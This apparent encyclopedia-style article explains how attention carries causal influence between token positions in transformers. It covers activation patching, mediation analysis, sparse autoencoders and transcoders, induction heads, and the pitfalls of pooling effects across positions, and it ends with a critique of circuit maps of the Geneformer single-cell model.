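# Attention-mediated edges between token positions in transformer circuits, and mediation analysis as a way to find them

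## Positions, features, circuits and patching

In a transformer, the neural network design behind current large language models, an attention-mediated edge is a causal link that runs through attention from one part of the computation to a later part. Attention is the operation that combines information from different places in the input. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a network's output from its internal activity, look for these links because much of what a language model does depends on words that are far apart, as when a verb agrees with a subject several words back or a sentence ends with a name from its opening clause. One of their main tools is mediation analysis, a method from causal inference that splits an effect into the parts carried by different paths.

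A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a token's position is its place in the input. The model turns each token into a vector called an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and then keeps one running vector per position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's original embedding and everything the layers have added so far. What an early layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them adds its negative.

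A layer has two parts, an attention sublayer and a small feed-forward network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron). Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write out what each part takes in. With x(l, t) for the stream at position t on entry to layer l, and m(l, t) for the stream between the two sublayers, their equations are:

m(l, t) = x(l, t) + Σₕ attnₕ( x(l, t) ; x(l, 1), …, x(l, t) )

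x(l+1, t) = m(l, t) + MLP( m(l, t) )

At position t, the MLP takes only the vector at t as input, while attention takes the vectors at every position up to t. The MLP is limited to position t even in models that run the two sublayers in parallel, such as the Pythia family. Transformers also rescale each vector before it enters a sublayer, but this normalization uses only the vector's own entries, so it doesn't move information between positions. If changing the third token alters anything at the seventh position, an attention head must have carried the change. Heads are the parallel units of an attention sublayer; GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 in each of its 12 layers. Each head uses queries and keys to compute how much to take from each visible position, and copies over a transformed version of the vector there, called the value.

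Elhage and colleagues also consider a model with no layers. It can predict the next token only from the current one, so at best it can reproduce how often one token follows another, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

At the last position, the model converts the final vector into one score, a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. To measure a behaviour, researchers usually compare two logits. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied sentences that name two people and then have one of them give something to the other. If Mary and John have gone to a store and the text breaks off at "John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". The logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference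 of 3.56, and it gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The ratio of two probabilities is the exponential of their logit difference, so 3.56 corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The right name still received only 49% of the probability on average, because many other words can follow "to". The logit difference excludes those words and compares only the two names.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference more than the alternatives, partly because it is close to linear in the residual stream, so the contributions of different components roughly add up. By contrast, a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. However, the logit difference also rises when an intervention only lowers the wrong answer's logit, so it is worth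 looking at the two logits separately.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Single neurons make poor units of explanation, since many of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, directions in the space of activations that each stand, ideally, for one property. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that finds such directions by learning to rebuild an activation from a few of them. In the form that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, give, it splits an activation x into

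x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

where the v's are the feature directions, the f's say how strongly each feature is active (nearly all are zero on any given token), b is a constant and ε is whatever the reconstruction misses. In Pythia-70M, a very small open model, Marks and colleagues found features that track whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. About 100 feature nodes accounted for most of that model's performance on subject-verb agreement, whereas it took around 1,500 neurons to account for half. The comparison flatters the features, because the smaller graphs also include the error terms ε, and each of those is a whole vector rather than a single number.

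A transcoder has the same shape as an SAE and a different target. It takes the input of an MLP and learns to produce that MLP's output, again from a few active features:

TC(x) = W_dec · ReLU( W_enc · x + b_enc ) + b_dec

An SAE describes what an activation contains, while a transcoder replaces the MLP's computation on it. Transcoders make influence easier to trace, because the path between two features no longer runs through thousands of entangled neurons. To check whether transcoder features are harder to understand than SAE features, Dunefsky and colleagues rated 50 of each without knowing which was which. They judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers. When these replaced the MLPs in an 18-layer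 model, its most likely next token stayed the same on half of a varied set of test prompts.

Researchers disagree about how much transcoders improve on plain neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 open-source transcoders and found that a substantial fraction of the active features in late layers closely match single MLP neurons. The remaining features vary more between training runs. Transcoders were still better at reconstruction and at recovering fine-grained concepts, but a pruned set of neurons replaced the original MLP more faithfully.

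Both tools normally handle one position at a time, taking in the vector at position t and returning the features active there. Attention adds information from earlier tokens to that vector, but a standard SAE encodes each token independently of the features on the tokens before it, as Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) point out in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*. They instead give every feature a memory that fades at a learned rate. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains a subset of features to agree between neighbouring tokens, and *Priors in Time* (2025) predicts part of each activation from its past and encodes only the new part with sparse features. These designs capture how information persists along a text, but they do not identify the attention head that carried it.

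### Circuits

A circuit is a subgraph of the model's computation that accounts for some behaviour. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) allow a node to be any unit of the computation, from one neuron to a full layer, and draw an edge where the source has a causal influence on the target. The only other requirement is that the source comes earlier in the computation. Most of the work of finding a circuit is deciding which nodes and edges to keep.

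A node in a transformer circuit needs a position as well as a layer. Head 9 of layer 9 in GPT-2 small has a single set of weights, which the model applies at every position. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues describe, this head acts at the last position, where it copies the name "Mary" into the output. The circuit has 26 heads, or 18% of the heads in the model. But Wang and colleagues count each pair of head and position as a node, and the circuit contains only 1.1% of those pairs.

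A position-specific circuit can include an edge at the fourth token position and omit the same edge at the fifth, whereas a circuit that merges positions must include or omit it at every position. Merging is convenient when prompts differ in length, because the fifth token then has no fixed role across prompts. Marks and colleagues average effects separately at each position for sentences from a fixed template, but for free text they sum effects over positions before averaging.

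*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) measured two errors caused by summing an edge's effects across positions. The first is cancellation, where an edge with a large positive effect at one position and a large negative effect at another comes out near zero. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, allowing cancellation changed 17.1% of the edges in the top 1% of the ranking, while rankings from different samples of the data differed by 3.9%. The second error, which was about as large, is that summing favours edges with a small effect at many positions over an edge with a large effect at one. A merged graph also doesn't show how information moves between positions. Its edge from head A to head B is the same whether B took in A's output at its own position or from twenty tokens back.

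### Activation patching

To test whether a node matters, researchers change its activation and see how the output changes. Activation patching takes the new value from a run of the same model on another prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Here the Colosseum prompt is the clean one, the Louvre prompt is the counterfactual (many papers use "corrupted"), and the measure is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". The node might be the residual stream at the landmark's last token, halfway through the model's layers.

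In noising, the experimenter runs the counterfactual prompt, saves the activation at the node, and then runs the clean prompt with that saved activation in place of the model's own. Everything downstream recomputes. If the preference for "Rome" collapses, the clean activation was necessary. Denoising goes the other way: the clean activation goes into the counterfactual run, and if "Rome" comes back, the activation was sufficient to restore the answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, put denoising results on a common scale:

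effect = (LD patched − LD counterfactual) / (LD clean − LD counterfactual)

LD is the logit difference in each run. A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour.

The choice of counterfactual determines what the experiment can detect. The two landmark prompts name different landmarks but share the same language, grammar and type of question, so patching between them can reveal only components that depend on the landmark. Zhang and Nanda replaced key tokens with others of equal length, which keeps positions aligned between the two runs. They compared this with the older practice of adding random noise to the subject's embedding. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, noise produced peak effects two to five times as high as token replacement did. They suspect that noise puts the model into internal states that ordinary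 text never produces, and they offer tentative evidence for this.

Noising and denoising can give different results for the same circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a hypothetical model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. A head in the first layer copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the mixture of the two and raises the logit of "Prize". The counterfactual prompt consists of random words. Noising either embedding, the head or the neuron breaks the completion. Denoising one component at a time finds only the neuron. It misses the head, the only component that moves information between positions, because the copy of "Nobel" has no effect at a position that still holds a random word in place of "Peace".

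Redundancy creates the opposite problem. If either of two heads can perform a task alone, noising one of them changes nothing, while denoising finds both. Wang and colleagues found such backup heads in GPT-2 small, which take over copying the name only when the usual heads are disabled.

### The route of an influence

Patching each layer and position in turn maps where the relevant information is. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) does this for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, across 12 layers and 15 positions. The position of the correct name shows a positive effect throughout the network, and the last position becomes the active site by layers 10 and 11. Information has evidently moved from the name to the end of the sentence. But each cell in the map records the total effect of one patch through all routes to the output, and finding the heads involved took a separate sweep over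 heads.

Circuits with different structures can also have the same total effects. Component A might affect C only through B, or it might affect C directly while B reads from A and boosts or dampens the signal. Heimersheim and Nanda note that ordinary component patching gives identical results in the two cases. So an experiment can show that A influences B without showing whether the influence passed through attention, which heads carried it, or which position it came from.

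Well-designed prompts can narrow down where an effect comes from before any patching is done. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, split single words into two tokens and asked how Llama 2-7B, an open model from Meta, puts them back together. It reassembles "po" + "or" into something close to its representation of "poor", but it does badly with "err" + "or". The second token is the same in both, so any difference that arises at the second position must have come from the first, through attention. Patching the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, counting from 0) at the second position, from successful splits into failed ones, closed 53% of the gap between them, measured by the similarity of a late-layer vector to that of the intact word rather than by a logit difference. When the pairs shared their first token instead, the same patch closed 1%.

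Busigin and Pinter then narrowed down the route. Patching head 27 alone closed 17% of the gap, and patching heads 24 and 28 together closed another 7%, but patching all three at once closed 39%, well over the 24% sum. Nearly all of the effect came through the value vectors at the first position; patching queries, keys or attention patterns made almost no difference.

Even in this two-token case, part of the route stayed unclear. Patching the layer 2 MLP closed 28% of the gap, but that MLP reads a residual stream that the layer 1 heads have already written to, so the 28% could be the MLP's own contribution or the heads' signal passing through it. Busigin and Pinter needed the pairs with a shared first token to show that MLPs make a contribution of their own. In a longer prompt, a source can act on a later node at the same position both directly along the residual stream and through heads that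 read from that position, and matching tokens will not separate these two routes.

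## How an attention head moves information between positions

An attention head at position t computes a weighted sum over all the positions it can see, its own included. With x(s) for the residual stream at position s and the layer index left out, the head's output is

z(t) = W_O · Σₛ A(t, s) v(s), where v(s) = W_V x(s)

W_V turns the stream at each source position into a value vector, and W_O turns the mixture of values into a vector that the head adds to the stream at t. The weights A(t, s) are the attention pattern. They come from comparing one query, computed at t, with a key from each source position:

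A(t, s) = exp( q(t)·k(s) / √d ) / Σᵤ exp( q(t)·k(u) / √d ), where q(t) = W_Q x(t) and k(s) = W_K x(s)

Here d is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and the quantity inside the exponential is the attention score. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum, so the weights are positive and sum to one. A decoder such as GPT-2 must predict each token without access to later ones, so a causal mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero.

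Haklay and colleagues use this formula to derive three kinds of incoming edge: a value and a key from each visible position, and a query from position t itself. A head at the tenth position therefore has ten value edges, ten key edges and one query edge. Patching a value changes one term of the sum without changing the attention pattern. Patching a key changes one score, while patching the query can change all of them.

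Elhage and colleagues regroup the four weight matrices into two, W_OV = W_O W_V and W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K. The head then becomes

z(t) = Σₛ A(t, s) W_OV x(s), with score(t, s) = x(t)ᵀ W_QK x(s) / √d

The QK matrix determines how much position t attends to position s. The OV matrix determines what the head adds at t for each unit of that attention. In GPT-2 small, both matrices are 768 by 768 because the residual stream is 768 wide, but each query, key and value vector has only 64 entries. A head therefore responds to only a small part of the residual stream at each position.

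The separation between the QK and OV matrices also limits what a head can do. In a one-layer, attention-only model, the QK matrix relates an earlier token to the current one, and the OV matrix relates that earlier token to the next one. No matrix in the head relates the current token to the next. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights of their models.

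A large attention weight can have a small effect. When no token matches a head's query, the head often attends to a default token with a small value vector, such as the first token in the text. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by the length of the value vector when they plot attention patterns. This product measures only how much information the head moves, and later layers may not use that information.

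Many current models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. The distance between two positions therefore affects the attention score without appearing anywhere in the residual stream, so *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) gives each head a different QK matrix for every distance. *Exact finite attention responses from RoPE derivatives* (Huang, Chlon and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the rotation contributes to the change in attention when a prompt's words are reordered. In the first layer of a Qwen2.5 model, the changed rotation accounted for essentially all of the change in attention. At layers 14 and 21, about 94% to 98% of it came from changes in the vectors themselves, because earlier layers had already processed the words in their new order.

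### Changed contents and changed weights

Write u(s) = W_OV x(s) for the content that a head would add at t if all its attention were on position s. Its output is then Σₛ A(t, s) u(s). Suppose that an intervention somewhere upstream changes the contents to u + Δu and the weights to A + ΔA. Multiplying out the new sum and subtracting the old one gives

Δz(t) = Σₛ A·Δu + Σₛ ΔA·u + Σₛ ΔA·Δu

A change in an attention head's output splits exactly into three terms, however large the change. The effect of the value path is the old attention weights times the change in contents. The effect of the routing path, which runs through queries and keys, is the change in weights times the old contents. The third is a joint term, which is nonzero only if some position changes in both weight and content.

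Suppose a head attends to two source positions with weights 0.75 and 0.25, and their contents are the single numbers 4 and 0. The output is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 0 = 3. Now the first source changes, which makes its content 8 and both weights 0.5.

| | Weights | Contents | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75, 0.25 | 4, 0 | 3 | |
| New contents, old weights | 0.75, 0.25 | 8, 0 | 6 | +3 |
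| New weights, old contents | 0.5, 0.5 | 4, 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Both new | 0.5, 0.5 | 8, 0 | 4 | +1 |

The value path alone contributes +3 and the routing path alone −1, which add up to +2, but the output rose by only 1. The difference is the joint term. The first source's attention weight fell by 0.25 while its content grew by 4, so the joint term is −0.25 × 4 = −1. A researcher who froze the attention pattern at its original weights would have reported an effect of +3, three times the true effect.

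Freezing the attention weights is still common because it makes a head's output a linear function of the source vectors, so effects from different sources add up. Elhage and colleagues point out that in an attention-only model, freezing them also makes the logits a linear function of the tokens. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that freezing separates every path through the attention weights from the paths through the values.

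The three totals are well defined, but there is no unique way to divide them among source positions. The changes in the weights always sum to zero, so subtracting the same constant from every source's content leaves the total routing effect unchanged. In the table, with nothing subtracted, the first source, which lost weight, accounts for the whole routing effect of −1, because the second has content 0. Huang and colleagues subtract the head's original output, here 3, so the first source accounts for −0.25 × (4 − 3) = −0.25 and the second for 0.25 × (0 − 3) = −0.75. Both divisions are arithmetically correct, so any claim about how much of a routing effect a position caused depends on the constant chosen.

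Huang and colleagues measured how much leaving out the joint term worsens predictions in two small Qwen2.5 models. They replaced the keys and values of selected stretches of text with those from another prompt, and predicted the effect on the margin of the model's answer. Adding the joint term to the sum of the separate key and value effects cut the average prediction error by between 89% and 99.6% in all six settings. The absolute reduction varied widely. For a retrieval task in the larger model, the error fell from 0.108 to 0.008 at layer 21, but only from 0.0033 to 0.0001 at layer 14. The joint term shrinks with the square of the size of the edit, so it matters little for small edits but can matter more in activation patching, which replaces whole activations.

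Do and Thai (2026), in *A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers*, work out the corresponding formula for very small changes. For a source at another position, it amounts to

δz(t) ≈ A(t, s) · δu(s) + A(t, s) · [u(s) − z(t)] · δscore(t, s)

The first part is the value path and the second is the routing path through the key. There is no joint term, since the product of two very small changes is negligible. The bracket shows that extra attention to s changes the output only if the content at s differs from what the head already outputs, so moving attention among identical contents does nothing. In the numerical example, the first source's score has to fall by about 1.10 to bring the weights from 0.75 and 0.25 to an even split. The formula then predicts 0.75 × 4 − 0.75 × (4 − 3) × 1.10, or about +2.2, while the true effect is +1. This is closer than the frozen-attention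 estimate, but the error of about 1.2 is still larger than the effect itself.

Changes in routing can also make a disturbance grow when it would otherwise die out. Do and Thai searched four transformer architectures for directions in which a small difference between two activations shrinks if the attention weights are fixed but grows if the weights can change in response. They found such directions, in some cases only when the query and key effects acted together.

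### Competition between positions

Because the weights sum to one, increasing the attention to one position reduces the attention to all the others. Suppose a head has three sources with exponentiated scores of 2, 1 and 1, so the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. If the first position has content 4 and the other two have content 0, the output is 2. If only the key at the second position then changes, raising its exponentiated score from 1 to 5, the weights become 0.25, 0.625 and 0.125, and the output falls to 1.

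Nothing at the first position changed, and the second had no content to deliver before or after. The second position still had a causal effect on the output, because it reduced how much the head took from the first. An edge from the second position to t can thus change how much of another position's content reaches t. Patching the value at the second position would have missed this effect, and so would freezing the attention pattern. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) note in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that explaining why a head attended to one position may require explaining why it did not attend to the others.

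The routing path can change through the key at the source position or the query at t. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) compares the importance of the two in experiments that inject a concept into a model's activations and test whether the model reports it. The change in each attention score splits exactly into a key term and a query term. In every model and set of concepts, removing the key term disturbed the attention pattern more than removing the query term did, by a factor of about three to seven over the full context. The comparison somewhat favours the key term, because that term pairs the changed keys with the new query and so includes the product of the two changes. The result also covers only selected heads in one task.

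How an experimenter changes the source also affects which path responds. *Whose Effect Is It?* compares replacing the entire vector at a position with editing it along a single learned direction. The learned edit can raise a later position's attention to the source even when replacing the whole vector would not change that attention, because the head is insensitive to the difference between the two original vectors. A routing effect found with such an edit may therefore not be one that the two prompts produce.

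### Routes within and between positions

If the source is at position 3 and the target at position 7, every route from source to target passes through at least one attention head, so the edge is called attention-mediated. The term doesn't specify how much of the computation happens outside attention. For example, an MLP at position 3 may transform the source's signal before a head moves it, and an MLP at position 7 may transform the head's output.

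If the source and target are both at position 7, the source can affect the target in more ways. Its output may stay in the residual stream until the target reads it, or it may pass through the MLPs in between, and neither route involves attention. A head at position 7 may also attend to its own position and add a transformed version of what it finds there. Or the source may change the head's query, so that the head takes more from position 3 and less from position 5. The target then changes because different content has arrived from other positions.

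Kamath and colleagues hold attention patterns fixed in their attribution graphs, and they describe the influence between two features at one position as partly direct and partly mediated by attention to that same position. This description is complete when patterns are frozen, because freezing removes the query route. When patterns can change, a large attention-mediated effect within one position does not imply that any head attended to that position, because the effect can act through the query. The query term in Do and Thai's full formula likewise appears only when the changed position is the one where the head writes its output.

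All of this assumes a decoder, where information moves only towards later positions, so nothing that leaves position 7 can return to it. When a researcher changes a source at position 7 and follows its effect on a later layer at the same position, the keys and values at positions 1 to 6 stay unchanged. A bidirectional encoder such as BERT has no causal mask, so position 7 can affect position 3 in one layer, and position 3 can affect position 7 in the next. An edge within one position may then pass through another position and back, and preventing position 7 from attending to itself would not block that path.

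### Induction heads

Influence between positions often takes more than one step. The best-known example is the induction head, which continues sequences that have occurred before. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer attention-only models but not in one-layer ones. Kamath and colleagues illustrate this behavior with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally".

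In the simplest version, a head in an earlier layer attends from "Sally" to the previous token, "Aunt", and writes that token's identity into the residual stream at "Sally". In a later layer, the induction head's query at the second "Aunt" matches the key at "Sally", which contains this information, so the head attends there. Its OV matrix then copies "Sally" into the residual stream at the last position, which raises the logit of that name.

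The induction head moves "Sally" to the end of the text through its values, while the previous-token head moves "Aunt" to the position of "Sally", where it enters the induction head's key and affects only where that head attends. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, and they use Q- or V-composition for cases where an earlier head's output enters a later head's query or value. The first "Aunt" therefore helps cause the prediction even though no head on this route copies its content to the last position. Freezing the induction head's attention pattern would preserve the edge from "Sally" to the output but remove the influence of the first "Aunt" on where the head attends. In Busigin and Pinter's split-word experiments, by contrast, nearly everything passed through values, so freezing the pattern would have lost little.

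Kamath and colleagues report that an earlier attribution graph for the Aunt Sally prompt had a strong edge from "Sally" to the output but did not show why the model attended to "Sally". Feature-level explanations of attention scores are meant to show this.

The evidence for the mechanism in small models is fairly strong. Elhage and colleagues gave their model sequences of random tokens repeated three times, so statistics about which word usually follows which were useless, and the heads still attended to the token after the earlier match. The weights also fit the account, since the QK matrices, combined with the previous-token head, favour matching tokens, and the OV matrices favour copying. A diagram in the original analysis suggested that the induction heads relied on a single head in the first layer, but this came from a software bug. The corrected version kept the link to the previous-token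 head but showed that two of the induction heads also drew on a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the two-hop account is a minimal version of what happens even in a two-layer model.

The role of induction heads in larger models is less certain. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) presents evidence that they play a major role in in-context learning in general, meaning a model's ability to pick up patterns from its prompt, but acknowledges that the definition of an induction head had been vague. The mechanism appears abruptly during training, and *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that longer contexts delay its appearance.

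Some tasks require a third hop. D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Selective Induction Heads*, trained attention-only transformers on artificial sequences in which each token depends on the one a fixed number of steps back. That number differs between sequences, and the model has to infer it from context. Their three-layer construction scores each possible distance in the first layer, pools the scores over the whole past in the second, and attends to the token at the best-fitting distance in the third. Three-layer models trained from scratch showed the same attention patterns, whereas two-layer models could not solve the task. Where the last head attends depends on evidence from nearly every earlier position, so its attention to one token can't be traced to a single source.

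### The number of paths

When the output of one head enters the value of another, the two behave like a single head whose attention pattern is the product of their patterns and whose OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. For example, if two heads in successive layers each attend to the previous token, the combination attends two tokens back. With more abstract patterns, a pair could attend to the subject of the previous clause.

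GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 9,504 pairs and 380,160 triples of heads in different layers. At each layer, a value path can either stay on the residual stream or pass through one of the H heads, so L layers give (H + 1)ᴸ − 1 chains with at least one head. With the 12 heads per layer of GPT-2 small, that is 12 chains for one layer, 168 for two, and about 23 trillion for all twelve. Distinguishing whether a signal enters each head through its query, key or value raises the number of options per layer from 13 to 37. The count also does not include the different intermediate positions a chain may pass through between source and target.

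Most of these chains may contribute very little. Elhage and colleagues tested this in their two-layer model by saving all the attention patterns, then running the model with those patterns fixed while limiting how many heads in a row a value could pass through. They compared the model's loss at each limit to measure the contribution of chains of each length, and found that pairs of heads connected through values added little. The test did not measure pairs connected through keys, which the induction heads in the same model depended on. Elhage and colleagues also suspected that virtual heads matter more in larger models.

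The edge between two features several layers apart is a sum over all the paths between them, so its strength alone does not show which heads carried the signal. Kamath and colleagues consider it computationally difficult to divide such an edge among its paths, so they place features at every layer, which prevents any edge from passing through more than one head in sequence.

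## What is lost when features are analysed one position at a time

A prompt of 250 tokens contains 31,125 pairs of different positions. To avoid checking them all, studies of features often compare features only within a position or add up each feature's effects over all positions. These shortcuts can lead a researcher to miss a real edge, report a false one, merge two routes into one number, or pool effects that differ between positions.

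### Missed and false edges

The word after "The athlete that the managers like" should be a singular verb such as "does", to agree with "athlete". Marks and colleagues traced this kind of agreement in Pythia-70M and in Gemma-2-2B, a larger open model from Google. In Pythia, features at the subject's position detect whether it is singular or plural, and features one position later detect the start of the relative clause. Attention carries the subject's number to the clause's last word, where it helps select the verb form. A researcher who compared only the features at "like" would miss the edge from "athlete" and see the number information appear in a late layer with no source in the earlier layers at that position.

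The gap would be harder to notice in Gemma, which also has features that track whether a noun phrase is singular or plural and stay active until the phrase ends. At "like", such a feature promotes the right verb form, so a single-position graph would have a plausible starting point even though the feature's information also came from "athlete". The circuits that Marks and colleagues annotated recover only 21% of each model's performance, so there may be other routes.

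A false edge can arise when two features at one position have a common cause at an earlier one. Suppose a head in layer 3 copies the subject's number to the last position, where it activates feature A, and a head in layer 4 copies it there too, where it activates feature B. In a set of 100 sentences, 50 have plural subjects, and A and B are both active in exactly those 50. They correlate perfectly and A comes first, so a graph built from co-activation would include an edge from A to B. But ablating A (setting its activation to zero) would leave B unchanged, because B gets its information from the subject.

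Co-activation can therefore suggest edges, but confirming them takes an intervention. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, tested such suggestions in Pythia-160M. They looked for cases where a feature of the residual stream before layer 8 and a feature of that layer's MLP output jointly predict a target feature in the stream after the layer. Activation statistics from 20 million tokens gave 262,735 candidates. When they removed the MLP feature's contribution, the target changed by at least two of its standard deviations in 38,125 cases, or 14.5%. Most candidates therefore did not have a strong causal effect, though the threshold is strict and a candidate can fail it without having a common cause at an earlier position.

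### Merged routes

Ablating the source rules out a false edge but doesn't show which route the effect took. Suppose ablating a feature at position 7 lowers a later feature at the same position by 4. In one model, the whole effect runs along the residual stream. In another, the ablation lowers the target by 6 through the residual stream and raises it by 2 through a head that reads from position 7. If these effects add, the total is −4 in both models. Blocking the head would leave the effect at −4 in the first model and change it to −6 in the second.

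### Pooled positions

Haklay and colleagues measured the two errors of pooling, cancellation and the overestimation of edges with small effects at many positions, by comparing rankings. Let g(e, t, x) be the score of edge e at position t in example x. It estimates how much the logit difference would change if the edge took its value from the counterfactual prompt. They ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task by three totals, which can be called the full, net and peak scores:

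full(e) = Σₓ Σₜ |g(e, t, x)|

net(e) = Σₓ |Σₜ g(e, t, x)|

peak(e) = Σₓ maxₜ |g(e, t, x)|

The cancellation test compares the full and net rankings. These differ only in whether the absolute value comes before or after the sum over positions, so any disagreement comes from positive and negative scores cancelling within an example. The overestimation test compares the full and peak rankings. Three invented edges in a single example show how far the rankings can diverge:

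| Edge | Scores | Full | Net | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10 at one position, −9 at another | 19 | 1 | 10 |
| B | +2 at each of eight positions | 16 | 16 | 2 |
| C | +12 at one position | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Edge A ranks first by full score, edge B by net score and edge C by peak score. In GPT-2 small, Haklay and colleagues took the top edges from each ranking and measured the share of edges on one list that were missing from another. As a control, they computed the same total on three subsets of the data and compared the resulting lists.

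| Share of top edges that differ | Top 1% | Top 5% | Top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation test | 17.1% | 13.4% | 12.1% |
| Control | 3.9% | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| Overestimation test | 17.5% | 14.6% | 12.4% |
| Control | 3.6% | 2.1% | 2.2% |

About one in six of the top 1% of edges changes with the pooling method, more than four times the share that changes between data subsets. The rankings also differ most at the top, where researchers choose the edges for a circuit.

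The tests do not show which ranking is right. Edge B in the example may matter more in total than edge C, and it is overestimated only if the ranking should favour a large effect at one position. The gradient method used to compute these scores applies only to edges within a position, so neither test covers the edges that attention creates between positions.

The sparse feature circuits method of Marks and colleagues keeps token positions separate only when all the sentences follow one template. The same feature at two positions then counts as two nodes. For other text, the method includes each feature once in the circuit and sums its signed effects across positions, so opposite effects can cancel.

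### Circuit maps of single-cell models

Some of the largest feature maps come from biology, and they combine the different routes between features and pool across token positions. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) studied Geneformer, an 18-layer transformer trained on gene activity in about 100 million single cells. Each token is a gene, and the input for a cell is a list of genes ranked by activity. Kendiukhov ablated each of 4,065 features at layer 5 in 20 cells from a leukaemia cell line and measured how the features at layers 6, 11 and 17 changed. This produced 1,393,850 significant edges, about 343 per ablated feature.

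An edge counted as significant if the average change was more than half a standard deviation and had the same sign in over 70% of cells. These thresholds include no correction for the number of possible pairs of source and target features, which is roughly 56 million. About 2.5% of those pairs counted as significant edges.

A companion paper, Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, gives the ablation procedure step by step. With h for the hidden state at the source layer and z for its SAE activations, the edited state is

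h_ablated = h + decode(z with feature f set to zero) − decode(z)

No quantity in this formula has a position index, so the ablation appears to change every gene token in the cell where the feature was active, all at once. The model then recomputes all later layers, and the SAEs at those layers encode the results.

Kendiukhov computes effect sizes over cells, but neither paper states how the changes at a cell's many gene tokens are combined into one number for that cell. Whatever the rule, the resulting edge does not record token positions, so it could represent a feature's effect on another feature at the same gene or at a gene hundreds of places down the list. If the rule is a signed sum or average, opposite changes at different genes also cancel.

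The edges are total effects, because Kendiukhov holds nothing fixed after layer 5. An effect on layer 6 can travel along the residual stream, through that layer's MLP or through any of its 18 attention heads, and an effect on layer 17 can pass through twelve such layers. Ablating and measuring a single gene token would not have isolated the residual route either, because Geneformer, like BERT, has no causal mask, so an effect could travel to another gene and back.

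In one set of Geneformer circuits, a DNA-damage feature at layer 0 affects a similar feature at layer 5, with an effect size of −3.84, and the layer 5 feature affects a cell-division feature at layer 17, at −2.66. The layer 0 feature also has a total effect of −2.30 on the layer 17 feature, which includes whatever passed through the layer 5 feature. Kendiukhov describes this as a skip connection that bypasses the layer between, but to show a bypass, the experimenter would have to hold the layer 5 feature at its original value and check that some effect remained.

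To calculate an edge's weight, Marks and colleagues change the source, keep all the nodes between source and target at their clean values, and estimate how the resulting change in the target affects the output. Some of those nodes are features of an attention sublayer's output, so a route from "athlete" to "like" appears in the graph as an edge into an attention feature at "like". But that output combines all the sublayer's heads, so the edge doesn't identify the head responsible.

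A chain of features can also look like redundancy when only total effects are measured. Kendiukhov ablated sets of three related features, one each from layers 0, 5 and 11. For features from the same biological pathway, the combined effect averaged 59% of the sum of the three separate effects, which Kendiukhov interprets as redundancy. But a chain would also give a figure below 100%. If the first feature acts only through the second, and the second only through the third, ablating all three may have no more effect than ablating one. In that extreme case the figure would be 33%, even though no feature could compensate for the loss of another.

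Co-activation also supports the maps less than it seems to. Kendiukhov reports that 91% to 95% of the features that ablation affected were also targets in a separate graph of features that tend to be active together, and takes this as validating both methods. But at each of the three layers compared, that graph included between 4,101 and 4,369 of the 4,608 features, so a random selection of features would have overlapped with it by 89% to 95%.

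### Averaging over a whole message

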